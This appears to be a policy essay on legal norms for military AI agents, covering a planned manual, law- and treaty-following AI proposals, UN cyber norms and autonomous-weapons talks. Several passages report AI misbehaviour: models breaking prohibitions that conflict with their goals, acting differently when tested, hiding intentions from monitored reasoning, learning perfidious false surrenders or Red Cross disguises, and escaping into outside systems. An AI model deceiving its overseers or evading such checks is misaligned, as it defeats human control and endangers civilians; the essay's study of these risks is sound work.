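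Timing is a bigger risk. Government experts will continue drafting the instrument on autonomous weapons until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), and the manual may come out that year. If states agree on wording shortly afterwards, even wording that is not binding, some of the manual's commentary will be out of date almost at once. The directors could plan an online supplement now.

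They could also improve the marks for selection and methodology without changing any rules, by publishing the drafters' names, the reasons for choosing them and the procedure for approving the text.

### Can a US military academy restate the law for everyone?

Russian officials distrusted the Tallinn Manuals because of their links to NATO, and a manual from an American military academy is even easier to criticise. The academy also belongs to a defence department that wants to adopt AI quickly. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from a Canadian think tank, describes a Pentagon memo of January 2026 that calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Under the memo, agents would do everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A critic can reasonably ask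 whether people employed by that department will describe legal limits on its plans impartially.

The project's members can reply that it has partners in four countries and has consulted many more people through workshops. They also criticise military practice in public. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026), by the manual's technology adviser, argues that military AI differs from commercial AI because others bear its consequences and secrecy is the default. The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the author's alone. It is limited evidence, but it suggests that drafters don't have to repeat the Pentagon's position.

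The range of partners answers only part of the objection. Four of the nine are military institutions, and none of the nine is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The academic partners are also less separate than the list suggests. Russell Buchan, who introduced the volume from the Reading workshop, works at Reading and has been a fellow of the Lieber Institute. Roscini wrote for that volume and has a chapter in a forthcoming book, edited by Wobma and colleagues, from the NATO-accredited cyber centre in Tallinn. If the manual cites both books in support of a rule, they are not fully independent sources.

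Such overlap is normal in a small field, and excluding everyone with a connection would leave too few specialists. Who can change the text matters more. Huang and Yang presented serious criticisms of existing law at the workshop in Singapore, but speaking there does not give them a vote on the rules. A co-director from outside NATO, with equal authority over the final draft, would answer the objection better than several more partners.

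### Whom the manual serves and what it leaves out

Of the three possible addressees, the manual is mainly for the state, which acts through its legal advisers. It should also serve the people who build and use the systems. The Lieber Institute names commanders among the manual's readers, and the Singapore centre adds technologists. Commanders need to know, for instance, how thoroughly the law requires them to check a machine's recommendation before acting on it.

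The manual does not appear to be a set of instructions for AI agents. Sze Hong Lam told the Singapore workshop that "treaty-following AI" might work where the rules are clear, but that the law of armed conflict has deep ambiguities. The special issue that came out of the workshop gives more attention to design. The Lieber Institute has published posts based on the issue about embedding human dignity in military AI and whether designers can make AI follow humanitarian law by default. The Centre for International Law's *New Special Issue Published* also lists civilian participation in digital conflict as a theme, which would include volunteers who launch agents against an enemy. These articles are not drafts of the manual, though they may influence its drafters.

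The project's title and all its announced topics concern warfare or military operations, though its descriptions do not expressly exclude the peacetime conduct of commercial agents. Peacetime is relevant where it affects a later war. In *Data Centers at War*, for example, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once fighting starts. Lie also spoke in Singapore about states' duties regarding peacetime cyber operations from their territory.

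If a private laboratory's research agent broke into a foreign hospital's computer systems while the two countries were at peace, a chapter on state responsibility might help the hospital's government decide whether it has a claim against the laboratory's state. The chapter would be unlikely to cover what the laboratory should have tested, how quickly it must report the break-in or what it owes the hospital. Those questions depend mostly on national law and on the laboratory's own rules for its agents.

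## Turning a legal rule into something an AI agent can follow

A military lawyer who reads "take feasible precautions" will think about what an officer could have checked in the time available. An AI agent about to shut down a computer needs much more detailed guidance on which facts it must establish first, what to do if it cannot establish them, how certain it has to be, and which meaning to give a disputed word. Manuals rarely go into this, because their intended readers are government legal advisers who can fill the gaps themselves. The Tallinn experts also recorded rival interpretations in their commentary, which is useful to a lawyer but may leave an agent with several answers to the same question and no instruction on which to choose.

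### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate laws into code, a few rules at a time. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is out of date, because language models can already read laws written in ordinary language. An agent could look up the rules that apply, keep track of changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

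They propose that developers build agents to serve their users loyally, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order and not use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever it expects its user to benefit. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government. Fear of prison or disgrace may deter an official from carrying out an illegal order, but it would not deter an agent, and immunity rules often protect governments from lawsuits afterwards.

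O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents to obey only some laws, giving priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They also want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this idea of a legal actor that is not a legal person the proposal's central innovation. The idea conflicts with the Oslo experts' view that humanitarian law imposes obligations on persons, not on weapons. But an army could use the same design without accepting the legal theory, by instructing its agents to refuse anything that would put the state in breach of its obligations.

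Deciding who should interpret the law for the agent is much harder. An agent that relies on its own judgment might reach what O'Keefe and colleagues call "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that the agent could not treat an action as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence or obtain a pardon.

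They admit that many rules binding a government never come before a court. This is a serious limitation in war. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, so a military agent would often be predicting a judgment that no court will ever give. The defence ministry's lawyers could supply the interpretation instead, but then the agent would protect people only as well as those lawyers do. If the agent could overrule them, software would be settling questions on which experts disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar problem about the US president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, but do not resolve it.

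They also don't think an agent should always refuse to take a legal risk. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants connected this with research on perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, such as speed limits. The participants also asked whether an agent should follow the literal text of a rule or its purpose. A judge can decide that case by case, but if a developer builds one answer into an agent, the agent applies it thousands of times before anyone reviews the results.

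### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, adapts the idea to international law. Two or more states would agree on a treaty and build their agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would breach it. The agents would have no legal duties of their own. The treaty would bind only the states, and the agents' design would help the states comply with it.

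The article describes one way an agent could check a planned action. The agent first lists the parts of the treaty the action might breach and considers their plausible meanings. If the meaning is still unclear, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of a body named in the treaty, and ranks the possible interpretations. It then estimates how likely the action is to be a breach. If the likelihood exceeds an "acceptable legal risk", which the states could define in the treaty, the agent refuses and looks for another way to reach its goal. Checking every action this way would take a lot of computation, so an agent might do it only when something seemed legally doubtful, or might reuse other agents' recorded reasoning.

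States would have two main options for interpretation. The first is to have agents apply the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Agents would also have to consider how states have applied the treaty since making it. An agent may struggle to find evidence of this practice, and a hostile state could falsify it. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence the answers of language models. False reports of state practice could mislead agents in the same way.

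States could instead set up a tribunal to interpret the treaty, one that could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced a real one. This would suit agents better, because they would get a single answer from a source that states could authenticate. But it would also give the tribunal a great deal of power, and states might leave the treaty if they disliked its rulings.

Even a clear procedure leaves some room for bias. When a treaty has two defensible meanings, a neutral judge would look for the better one, while a government's lawyer might choose the one that favours the government. According to the article, states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests altogether. Agents from two countries could therefore behave differently while following the same treaty.

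A manual could take the treaty's place in this design. A text does not have to be binding for a model to learn from it, and companies have already trained models on principles drawn from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. But other states would have less reason to trust the arrangement, because an army that trained its agents on a manual could change the text whenever it liked, unless it had promised them not to.

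The wording of a manual would also need to change. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a sophisticated agent might conclude that a treaty does not restrict it because the treaty binds states. Most manuals have the same weakness because their rules begin with phrases such as "a state must not". The simplest remedy is to name the agents covered and tell them directly what to do.

Teams of agents create another loophole. One agent might map a hospital's network, a second obtain a password and a third change a setting. Each could judge its own step lawful even though the combined operation is not. One agent, or preferably one officer, would have to be responsible for checking the whole plan.

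### Is the law of armed conflict too ambiguous?

At the Singapore workshop, Sze Hong Lam raised doubts about treaty-following AI, citing ambiguity in the law of armed conflict. According to the Centre for International Law, Lam also pointed to competing interpretations and strategic uncertainties, which make it very difficult to encode compliance fully.

*Treaty-Following AI* partly avoids the objection by concentrating on new treaties written for AI agents and leaving existing law to later work. States could make such treaties far longer and more precise than usual, since an agent can read thousands of pages. They could write separate rules for particular military bases or undersea cables. New treaties do not help an army whose agents must comply with the current law of armed conflict, however. Negotiators who cannot agree on a principle will also seldom agree on a large number of detailed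 rules.

People also have to apply ambiguous law, and nobody expects them to resolve every ambiguity beforehand. Some research suggests that language models can handle vague standards in a fairly human way. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of how people and models decide whether someone was negligent. Both jurors and models gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. This is encouraging for terms such as "feasible precautions". However, jurors' judgments about ordinary accidents are a poor guide to a commander's decisions in war, and armed forces have little shared practice with AI agents from which a model could learn which precautions are common.

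An agent could also refuse to act whenever the law is unclear. In peacetime this might only delay some work, but in war an agent that refuses to block an intruder because it is unsure who owns a server may leave a hospital on its own side exposed. Lam is probably right that nobody can encode the whole of this law, but an army can still write precise instructions for the clear parts and decide in advance who will handle the unclear ones.

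### Texts that already steer models

AI companies use written norms to shape their models, in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. Developers can train a model on such a text or put instructions in a system prompt, a hidden message that the model receives before the user's request. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published some of these materials. O'Keefe and colleagues found that leading companies were already telling their agents to follow the law, and took this as a sign that the companies thought it a reasonable goal.

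At least one company, Scale AI, has applied the approach to military work. It marketed its Defense Llama model as trained on a dataset that included the norms of international humanitarian law. Such training may teach a model to recognise a legal problem, but the marketing does not establish that an agent built on the model would refrain from attacking a valuable target when the attack would be unlawful.

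A general instruction to obey the law also leaves difficult questions open, such as which country's law applies when an agent in one state alters a server in another, or whether deleting data counts as an attack. If an army buys a commercial model, the company's training will influence how the model answers them. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that developers could change a model's legal views through further training, hidden prompts or filters on its output. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders criticise them, but another government would still need proof that the agents in use had received the same text.

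### Knowing the law and applying it

Tests suggest that language models have become good at answering legal questions. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's later model o3 received several A+ grades. On LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5.

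Models have also done well in international law. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case before the International Court of Justice. Judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, some nearly perfect, and praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o, like students but unlike professional judges, followed precedent and was not much influenced by a sympathetic portrait of the defendant.

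An experiment by the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis is more worrying for anyone who wants an agent to apply a manual. They asked language models about rules of customary international law. The models correctly described the method for identifying custom, and their conclusions looked plausible. But when Deeks and Hollis pressed them on their reasoning, it turned out that they had searched the literature generally and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations, instead of the evidence the method requires of what states do and accept as law. An officer who read only a model's explanation could easily have believed that it had followed the method.

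These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better on the same questions. But the tests measure what a model writes about the law. An agent also has to obey a rule when breaking it would help complete a task, and knowing more law does not guarantee that it will. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which models violated clear prohibitions in their instructions because the prohibitions conflicted with what seemed to be their main goal. Other models changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being tested.

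The user can make matters worse. In experiments on delegation, people found ways to encourage cheating without asking for it in detail, and machines complied with such requests much more often than human agents did. An officer who tells an agent to "get it done whatever it takes" might have a similar effect. Training may also have taught the agent to please its user, so that it favours a strained legal interpretation or assumes unlikely facts that would make the requested action lawful.

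Reading the agent's written reasoning is only a partial safeguard. When researchers penalised models during training for stating bad intentions in their reasoning, the models learned to leave those intentions out. Examiners should therefore change the facts of a case and check whether the agent's decision changes as the law requires. If an agent attacks a server whether or not a clinic uses it, examiners should not rely on its explanation, however well written.

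*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal controls that do not depend only on the agent's reasoning. Organisations would register each agent under the name of a legally responsible person and attach digital legal clauses to it, which a separate system would check as the agent acts. A clause could block every connection to an unapproved address, for example. This is safer than relying on the agent to remember an instruction, but it works best for rules that leave little to judgment. The paper lists defence use among the limits of the design and treats testing it in practice as an open question.

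### A server shared by an army and a clinic

Suppose two states that have both joined Additional Protocol I are at war. An officer tells an agent to disable a rented server that the enemy army uses to schedule fuel deliveries. The agent finds that a civilian clinic keeps its patient records and payroll on the same machine.

The server may be a military objective even though a clinic also uses it, provided that disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. The rule against attacking civilian objects would then not protect it. The rules on precautions and proportionality would still protect the clinic, as would the special rules on medical data.

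A lawyer can keep all this in mind while discussing the case with the officer. For an agent, the army could divide it into the following checks.

| Check | What the agent can do | When it must stop or ask |
|---|---|---|
| May it enter this network? | Compare the address with the officer's list | Stop if the address is not listed |
| Who uses the server? | Examine accounts and recent traffic | Ask if it cannot identify a user |
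| Is the server a military objective now? | Look for current fuel orders | Ask if the evidence is old, or if the army could switch to another server at once |
| Does the clinic depend on it? | Look for patient records and connected medical devices | Ask before any step that could interrupt care |
| Is there a less harmful method? | Find out whether it can suspend only the army's accounts | Ask if every method would affect the clinic |
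| Would the step be an attack? | Predict whether the server will need a restart, new software or new parts | Ask if the answer depends on a disputed interpretation |
| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | List the likely effects and how long they would last | Always ask, because an officer must weigh them against the military advantage |

If the agent can suspend the army's accounts without affecting the clinic's, it can probably proceed without asking, because the server keeps working, nobody loses any data, and the officer can reverse the suspension.

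The agent may be able to succeed only by wiping the operating system, which would leave the machine needing new software but no new parts. The Tallinn commentary gives no agreed answer on whether that is an attack, so it is also unsettled whether the rule on proportionality applies. An agent that has read the commentary could cite respected experts for either conclusion, and an agent that tends to please its user will probably choose the conclusion that lets it finish the job.

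The Tallinn experts' dispute over whether data is an object applies to the clinic's payroll. The minority's test depends on how serious the consequences of deleting the file would be, which the agent may be unable to predict. At the Singapore workshop, Thanapat Chatinakrob treated data with both civilian and military uses as a separate and difficult category. For example, the server might contain a settings file that both the clinic and the army need to log in. An agent given only a rule that protects civilian data would not know what to do with that file.

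The army should settle these points before it switches the agent on. It could instruct the agent to treat any loss of function, and any deletion of civilian data, as an attack that needs an officer's approval. Some governments would consider this stricter than the law, so a manual should not present it as binding on every state. The manual could include it as a recommendation under a separate heading, and explain which disputed interpretation it follows and why. This would give agents a usable instruction while leaving the legal question open.

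### How many decisions can an officer check?

Telling an agent to "ask an officer" may give officers more work than they can handle. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and misjudged the lawfulness of 0.5 per cent of them, it would make 50 wrong judgments a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. Many would be harmless, and some would be refusals of lawful actions. But an army that used copies of the same agent in twenty units could repeat one serious mistake twenty times before anyone noticed.

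If the agent referred the 2 per cent of actions it was least certain about, an officer would receive 200 requests a day. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 33 hours, so the officer would soon be approving them without reading them properly. The Oslo experts warned against this kind of nominal supervision. The officer would also never see the mistakes the agent was confident about.

The army could instead refer actions to officers based on their possible consequences. If only 60 of the 10,000 actions would alter a computer outside the army's own network, two officers could review all of them in five hours each. The agent could do routine work inside the network without prior review, subject to later spot checks. These figures are invented, but an army could measure the real ones in an exercise. It should then limit the number of outside operations to what its officers can review.

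Some attacks will leave no time for a ten-minute review. The army needs a default for those cases, and the safest one is usually a step it can undo. For example, the agent could block the server's traffic at the army's own gateway, then wait for an officer to review any action against the server itself.

### Deception that nobody ordered

An agent may also break a rule that its developers never thought to include. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. Suppose a simulated enemy holds its fire whenever it receives a signal of surrender. An agent scored on winning might learn to send the signal and then attack, even though nobody programmed it to.

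Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting their trust in a legal protection while intending to betray that trust. Armies may still use decoys and other ruses. Perfidy is worse because soldiers tricked by a false surrender may shoot the next people who really want to surrender.

A cyber agent that only defends its own network could learn a related deception. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese imagine an agent whose goal is to reduce the number of successful attacks. It might learn from past data that attackers usually avoid Red Cross systems. Defensive agents can often create decoys, so this one could make a military server look like a Red Cross server.

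Kwik and Wiese conclude that the army would probably be in breach even if nobody intended or foresaw the disguise. Article 38 of the Protocol prohibits improper use of the red cross emblem, regardless of whether the user meant to deceive anyone or succeeded. It is less clear whether an internet address or a traffic pattern counts as an emblem. But pretending to be an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if the army does it purely for defence.

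These rules are harder to apply to a false surrender that an AI agent has learned. Article 38 prohibits only deliberate misuse of the flag of truce, and perfidy requires an intention to betray. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, describes the mental state behind perfidy as one "capable of consciousness and intentionality". An officer who never expected the false surrender did not have that intention, and a court cannot simply attribute one to the software. The rule that most closely describes the conduct may therefore not apply, though the state might still be responsible for other breaches, such as failing to take precautions.

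An enemy can also exploit an agent's obedience to the law. The more reliably the agent respects medical signals, the more an enemy gains by faking them. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, Lieber Institute, 2026) gives an example. An AI surveillance system identifies an approaching convoy as medical because the vehicles transmit humanitarian codes, so a second system holds its fire. The convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders.

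They argue that the law already forbids this if people designed the convoy's system to exploit the other side's restraint, even though the system deceived only a machine. They think it should be enough that the false signal caused the machine to give the protection the law requires. Otherwise, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore medical signals. They leave open what should happen when a system learns the deception by itself and no person clearly intended it.

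Preventing a violation is easier than deciding whom to blame for it afterwards. At the Singapore workshop, Velenczei proposed a four-step review. Reviewers would establish which signals a system can send, examine whether its training rewards deception, have a red team try to provoke it, and require human oversight of any interaction that involves a protected signal. Kwik and Wiese suggest additional training that teaches agents which domains, signs and addresses they must never imitate, though they expect it to be technically difficult to combine with reinforcement learning.

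An army can write this part of the law as a short instruction that the agent must never send a signal of surrender, or of medical or Red Cross status, without an officer's approval. Software outside the agent could block the known signals. Testers should also include simulated enemies that respect those signals. If every simulated enemy keeps firing at a white flag, the agent gains nothing from a false surrender, and testers will not learn whether it would try one against an enemy that obeys the law.

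## Statements, codes and treaties as alternatives to a manual

Expert manuals take years to write and bind nobody. People who want norms for AI agents could choose something quicker, such as a joint statement by lawyers, or something binding, such as a treaty. The hospital case is a useful test for each. In it, an agent from a private laboratory in State A changes medicine doses on a hospital's server in State B.

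### Short statements with many signatures

The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace began during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hackers were attacking hospitals and vaccine researchers. Its convenors, the law professors Dapo Akande, Harold Koh and Duncan Hollis, held online workshops, drafted short statements of the law with other specialists, and invited international lawyers to sign them. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, said in a talk at Harvard Law School that they tried a grassroots approach because the groups already working on norms for cyberspace were "all stalemated".

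They have since issued several statements, each with more than 100 signatures, on subjects such as health care, elections and infrastructure. They worked faster than any manual group has, so they could time a statement to an event. Just Security published the third statement, on foreign interference in elections, less than a week before the 2020 US presidential election.

The first statement, on health care, came out in May 2020 and is a page or two long. Two of its points are relevant to the hospital case. The first is that states must not conduct cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for essential medical services in other countries. The second is that if a state knows, or should know, that an operation from its territory will harm health-care facilities abroad, it must take all feasible measures to stop it. State B could use the second point to argue that State A's cyber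 agency ought to have noticed the agent. But the statement does not mention, as a manual might, that Britain disputes this duty in cyberspace.

The number of signatures also doesn't show how many people support a particular rule, because a lawyer who doubts one sentence must either sign the whole text or not sign at all. Nor does it show how many specialists declined. The convenors' affiliations also matter under the International Law Commission's draft criteria. Hollis's CV (2026), for example, lists consultancy work for Microsoft's digital diplomacy programme since 2017. Microsoft has a commercial interest in rules against cyber attacks, though this does not discredit the statements.

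The group also plans to address AI. After an incident like the one in Australia, its members could probably agree within weeks that a state is responsible for its army's agents, and that a government must act if it knows a domestic company's agent is damaging a hospital abroad. They would have more trouble with a subject that needs several pages, such as when an updated agent requires a new weapons review. Koh says that the United Nations has quoted the group's work and that governments tend to accept norms that lawyers declare firmly. But he is judging his own project, and a UN quotation is weaker evidence of acceptance than a government adopting the rule as its own view.

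### Eight rules for civilian hackers

Most legal texts on cyber operations address states. In October 2023, two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, wrote eight rules for hackers. Civilians had joined cyber attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and they were unlikely to read the Tallinn Manual.

The rules are short commands. Hackers must not attack civilian objects, medical and humanitarian facilities, or anything the population needs to survive. They must avoid tools that spread automatically and cause indiscriminate damage, and do everything feasible to limit harm to civilians when they attack a military target. They must not threaten violence to spread terror or incite others to break the law. They must comply even if the enemy does not. Rodenhäuser and Vignati added four duties of states to restrain hackers. They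 presented the rules and duties as existing humanitarian law in plain language, so they did not need a diplomatic conference or a vote.

The BBC reported that the leader of Killnet, a pro-Russian group, at first asked why he should listen to the Red Cross, and that a group called Anonymous Sudan dismissed the rules as unworkable. In less than a week, however, Killnet and the IT Army of Ukraine, which were on opposite sides of the war, both publicly said they would follow the rules, although the IT Army noted that this might put it at a disadvantage. Both were loose groups with many anonymous members, so outsiders could not easily check whether the promises changed the groups' behavior.

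These rules are the closest precedent for instructions to AI agents. "Do not attack medical facilities" is much easier for an agent to follow than a rule about what states must do. Unlike the Red Cross, a developer can also train an agent on the rule, block known hospital addresses, and test the result. But someone still has to choose to install the rules, and hackers who ignore the Red Cross are unlikely to build agents that follow them.

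The rules would not cover the hospital case because it takes place in peacetime. A peacetime version for agents would have to rely on national hacking laws and on the disputed international rules about sovereignty and due diligence. It could still be published as recommended practice.

### Eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum

Governments have also written non-binding rules. The United Nations has hosted formal negotiations on cyber security since 2004. In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should help another state that asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure.

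Voluntary norms have some practical use. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a set of short essays from a British defence think tank, notes that France referred to violations of the norms in its first public attribution of a cyber attack. The Czech Republic has done the same. A government can criticise another state by citing the norms, without having to prove that it broke the law.

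The norms fit AI agents less well, because their drafters had deliberate attacks in mind. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, and the one on assistance concerns malicious acts. Israel proposed adding "malicious" before "ICT attacks" (attacks using information and communications technology) in a later UN report, and the other delegations accepted the change. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* remarks that nobody explained whether non-malicious attacks exist. The 2026 cases in which agents broke into outside systems without human instruction are arguably examples.

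That report came from a working group open to all 193 UN members, which negotiated from 2021 to July 2025. Western states mostly wanted to carry out the existing norms, while Russia and others wanted new ones and a binding treaty. States split the same way over proposals for a norm on AI. The United States and Israel warned against focusing too much on the risks of new technology, and negotiators shortened the paragraph on AI and quantum computing. They also did not adopt a practical checklist for applying the norms, although it had wide support.

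The main result was the permanent Global Mechanism, which will hold a plenary session each year and a review conference every five years. Two smaller groups will work in between, one on specific challenges and the other on helping states build their capacity. A proposal for a group on international law failed. According to RUSI, the most useful legal work of the preceding years happened outside the formal sessions, including efforts that led states to publish national positions.

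Every UN member can speak in this forum, but an AI company may not be able to attend. Organisations without consultative status at the UN need accreditation, and a single government can block it without giving a reason. The firms that know most about how agents escape could therefore be absent when states discuss the subject.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte 2026) examines what talks on military AI could learn from the cyber talks about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building, and where states might converge. Some of the cyber norms would need little rewriting to cover AI agents. States could reword the norm on territory, for instance, to say that they should not let an agent keep running from their territory once they know it is breaking into foreign systems.

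The cyber talks produced a directory of states' official contacts for cyber incidents, which might help the hospital more than any norm. If State B could use it to reach someone in State A who had the laboratory's emergency number, the two governments could stop the agent before deciding whether anyone had acted maliciously or broken a rule.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main treaty talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. Any of the convention's 128 parties can veto a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

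UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva that November, was the obvious occasion. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. A clear majority supported a less ambitious plan for a binding protocol by 2028. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement released midway through the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over force.

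Løvold, whose organisation supports a treaty, describes how the text weakened over the next two days. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and another passage suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. On Friday afternoon the draft became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the supporters of a treaty offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. A version from about 2 a.m. still mentioned negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia objected to all three words, and they were gone by 3.30.

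The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. According to 日本時事新聞, the expert group that drafts it will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view of it. The decision keeps the subject on the agenda and leaves open the possibility of a binding protocol. However, Russia and the United States, which campaigners accuse of blocking stronger language, can each veto such a protocol in 2028 too.

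Even a successful protocol would probably leave out the agent in the hospital and most military agents that defend networks, because the talks are about lethal autonomous weapons. The talks may also neglect what should happen when nobody controls the weapons. In an op-ed summarised in Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), the researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals neglect this question and concentrate on keeping people in control.

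One of Castellanos-Jankiewicz's examples is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago. The swarm's maker said AI had identified the targets within a selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that develop them. A treaty could create both, unlike a manual that restates existing law.

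### A treaty without the major powers

States that want binding rules can write a treaty without waiting for consensus. In October 1996, after negotiations under the same convention had failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty. Fourteen months later, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Koh suggested in his Harvard talk that an agreement on autonomous weapons could follow this model.

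Koh would include a "last clear chance" principle, under which the person who gives final approval for an action can be held accountable for the result. The principle suits a system that proposes a target to an officer. It is harder to apply to an agent that works for hours after someone switches it on, because the final human approval may come before anyone knows what the agent will do. The drafters would have to decide whether switching the agent on counts as final approval.

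Koh and the lawyer Beatrice Walton (September 2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed, given technology leaders' own warnings about it.

The mine treaty also shows the limits of this approach. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and five members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, have recently withdrawn. The countries with the most capable AI agents might also stay out of an AI treaty. Such a treaty could still affect them if its members promised to buy only agents that keep reliable logs and that an officer can stop, because exporters would then have a commercial reason to comply.

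Compliance would be harder to check than it was for mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but an army can change an agent's instructions in minutes. As *Treaty-Following AI* points out, monitoring how states deploy and direct their agents would be intrusive. Few armed forces would let foreign inspectors read the instructions for an agent that defends their networks.

Governments that want something less demanding than a treaty can sign a political declaration. Dozens have endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which sets out general principles of conduct but imposes no legal obligations or inspections.

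### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Speed | Precision | Participation | Binding force | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert manual | Usually two to six years | High, with room to record disagreement | A few dozen experts, sometimes after consulting states | None | A new edition, often years later |
| Oxford statement | Weeks or months | Low, a few principles | More than 100 signatories | None | A new statement |
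| Red Cross rules for hackers | Quick, with no approval by states | Moderate, short commands | ICRC advisers | None of their own, but they restate binding law | Easy, by publishing a new version |
| UN cyber norms | 11 years from the first talks | Low | 20 governments at first, now all UN members | None | Difficult, because it needs consensus |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons | From 2014 to at least 2028 | Not yet known | 128 parties | Undecided | Difficult, if it needs consensus again |
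| Treaty among willing states | 14 months for the mine treaty | Potentially high | Only states that want it | Binds its members | By agreement among members |

Manuals do best on precision, which a lawyer advising on a particular operation needs most. They take longer to produce than other expert texts, but less time than most negotiations between states. The exception is the mine treaty, which states negotiated quickly largely because the governments most likely to object had no veto. An AI company can change the written norms for its own models faster than experts or states can act, but other companies' agents would not have to follow those norms.

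Lawyers and states can also combine these instruments. Within weeks of a serious incident, lawyers could issue a statement of the few rules they agree on, and a manual could later add the evidence and the disputed cases. States could then decide which gaps need a treaty. But none of these texts would give State B's hospital a quick remedy unless State A also had a law that let officials make the laboratory stop its agent.

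### Should a manual come before a treaty?

Koh argues for having an expert text first: "You can't beat something with nothing." Armies already use AI, and the talks in Geneva may produce nothing binding in 2028. Until then, an officer who has to decide whether an agent may enter a foreign network needs the best available account of the law. A manual can also help against governments that refuse to join a treaty. A new treaty would not bind Russia without its consent, but customary law already does, and a manual can collect the evidence of that law.

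A manual would also help treaty negotiators by showing them where existing law ends. If its experts found no rule on how reliable an agent must be, or how soon a company must report an agent's escape, negotiators could put those questions on their agenda. The Oxford Manual of 1880 did not stop states from adopting the Hague Regulations in 1899, and it may have helped them do so.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that 19 years is too long to wait for rules on AI agents. The Geneva talks also show how a manual could make a treaty less likely, as Lijnzaad suspects. As the text weakened, a promise to codify existing law replaced a commitment to make new law. If a respected manual existed, a government that opposes a treaty could say that experts have done the codifying and the talks can end.

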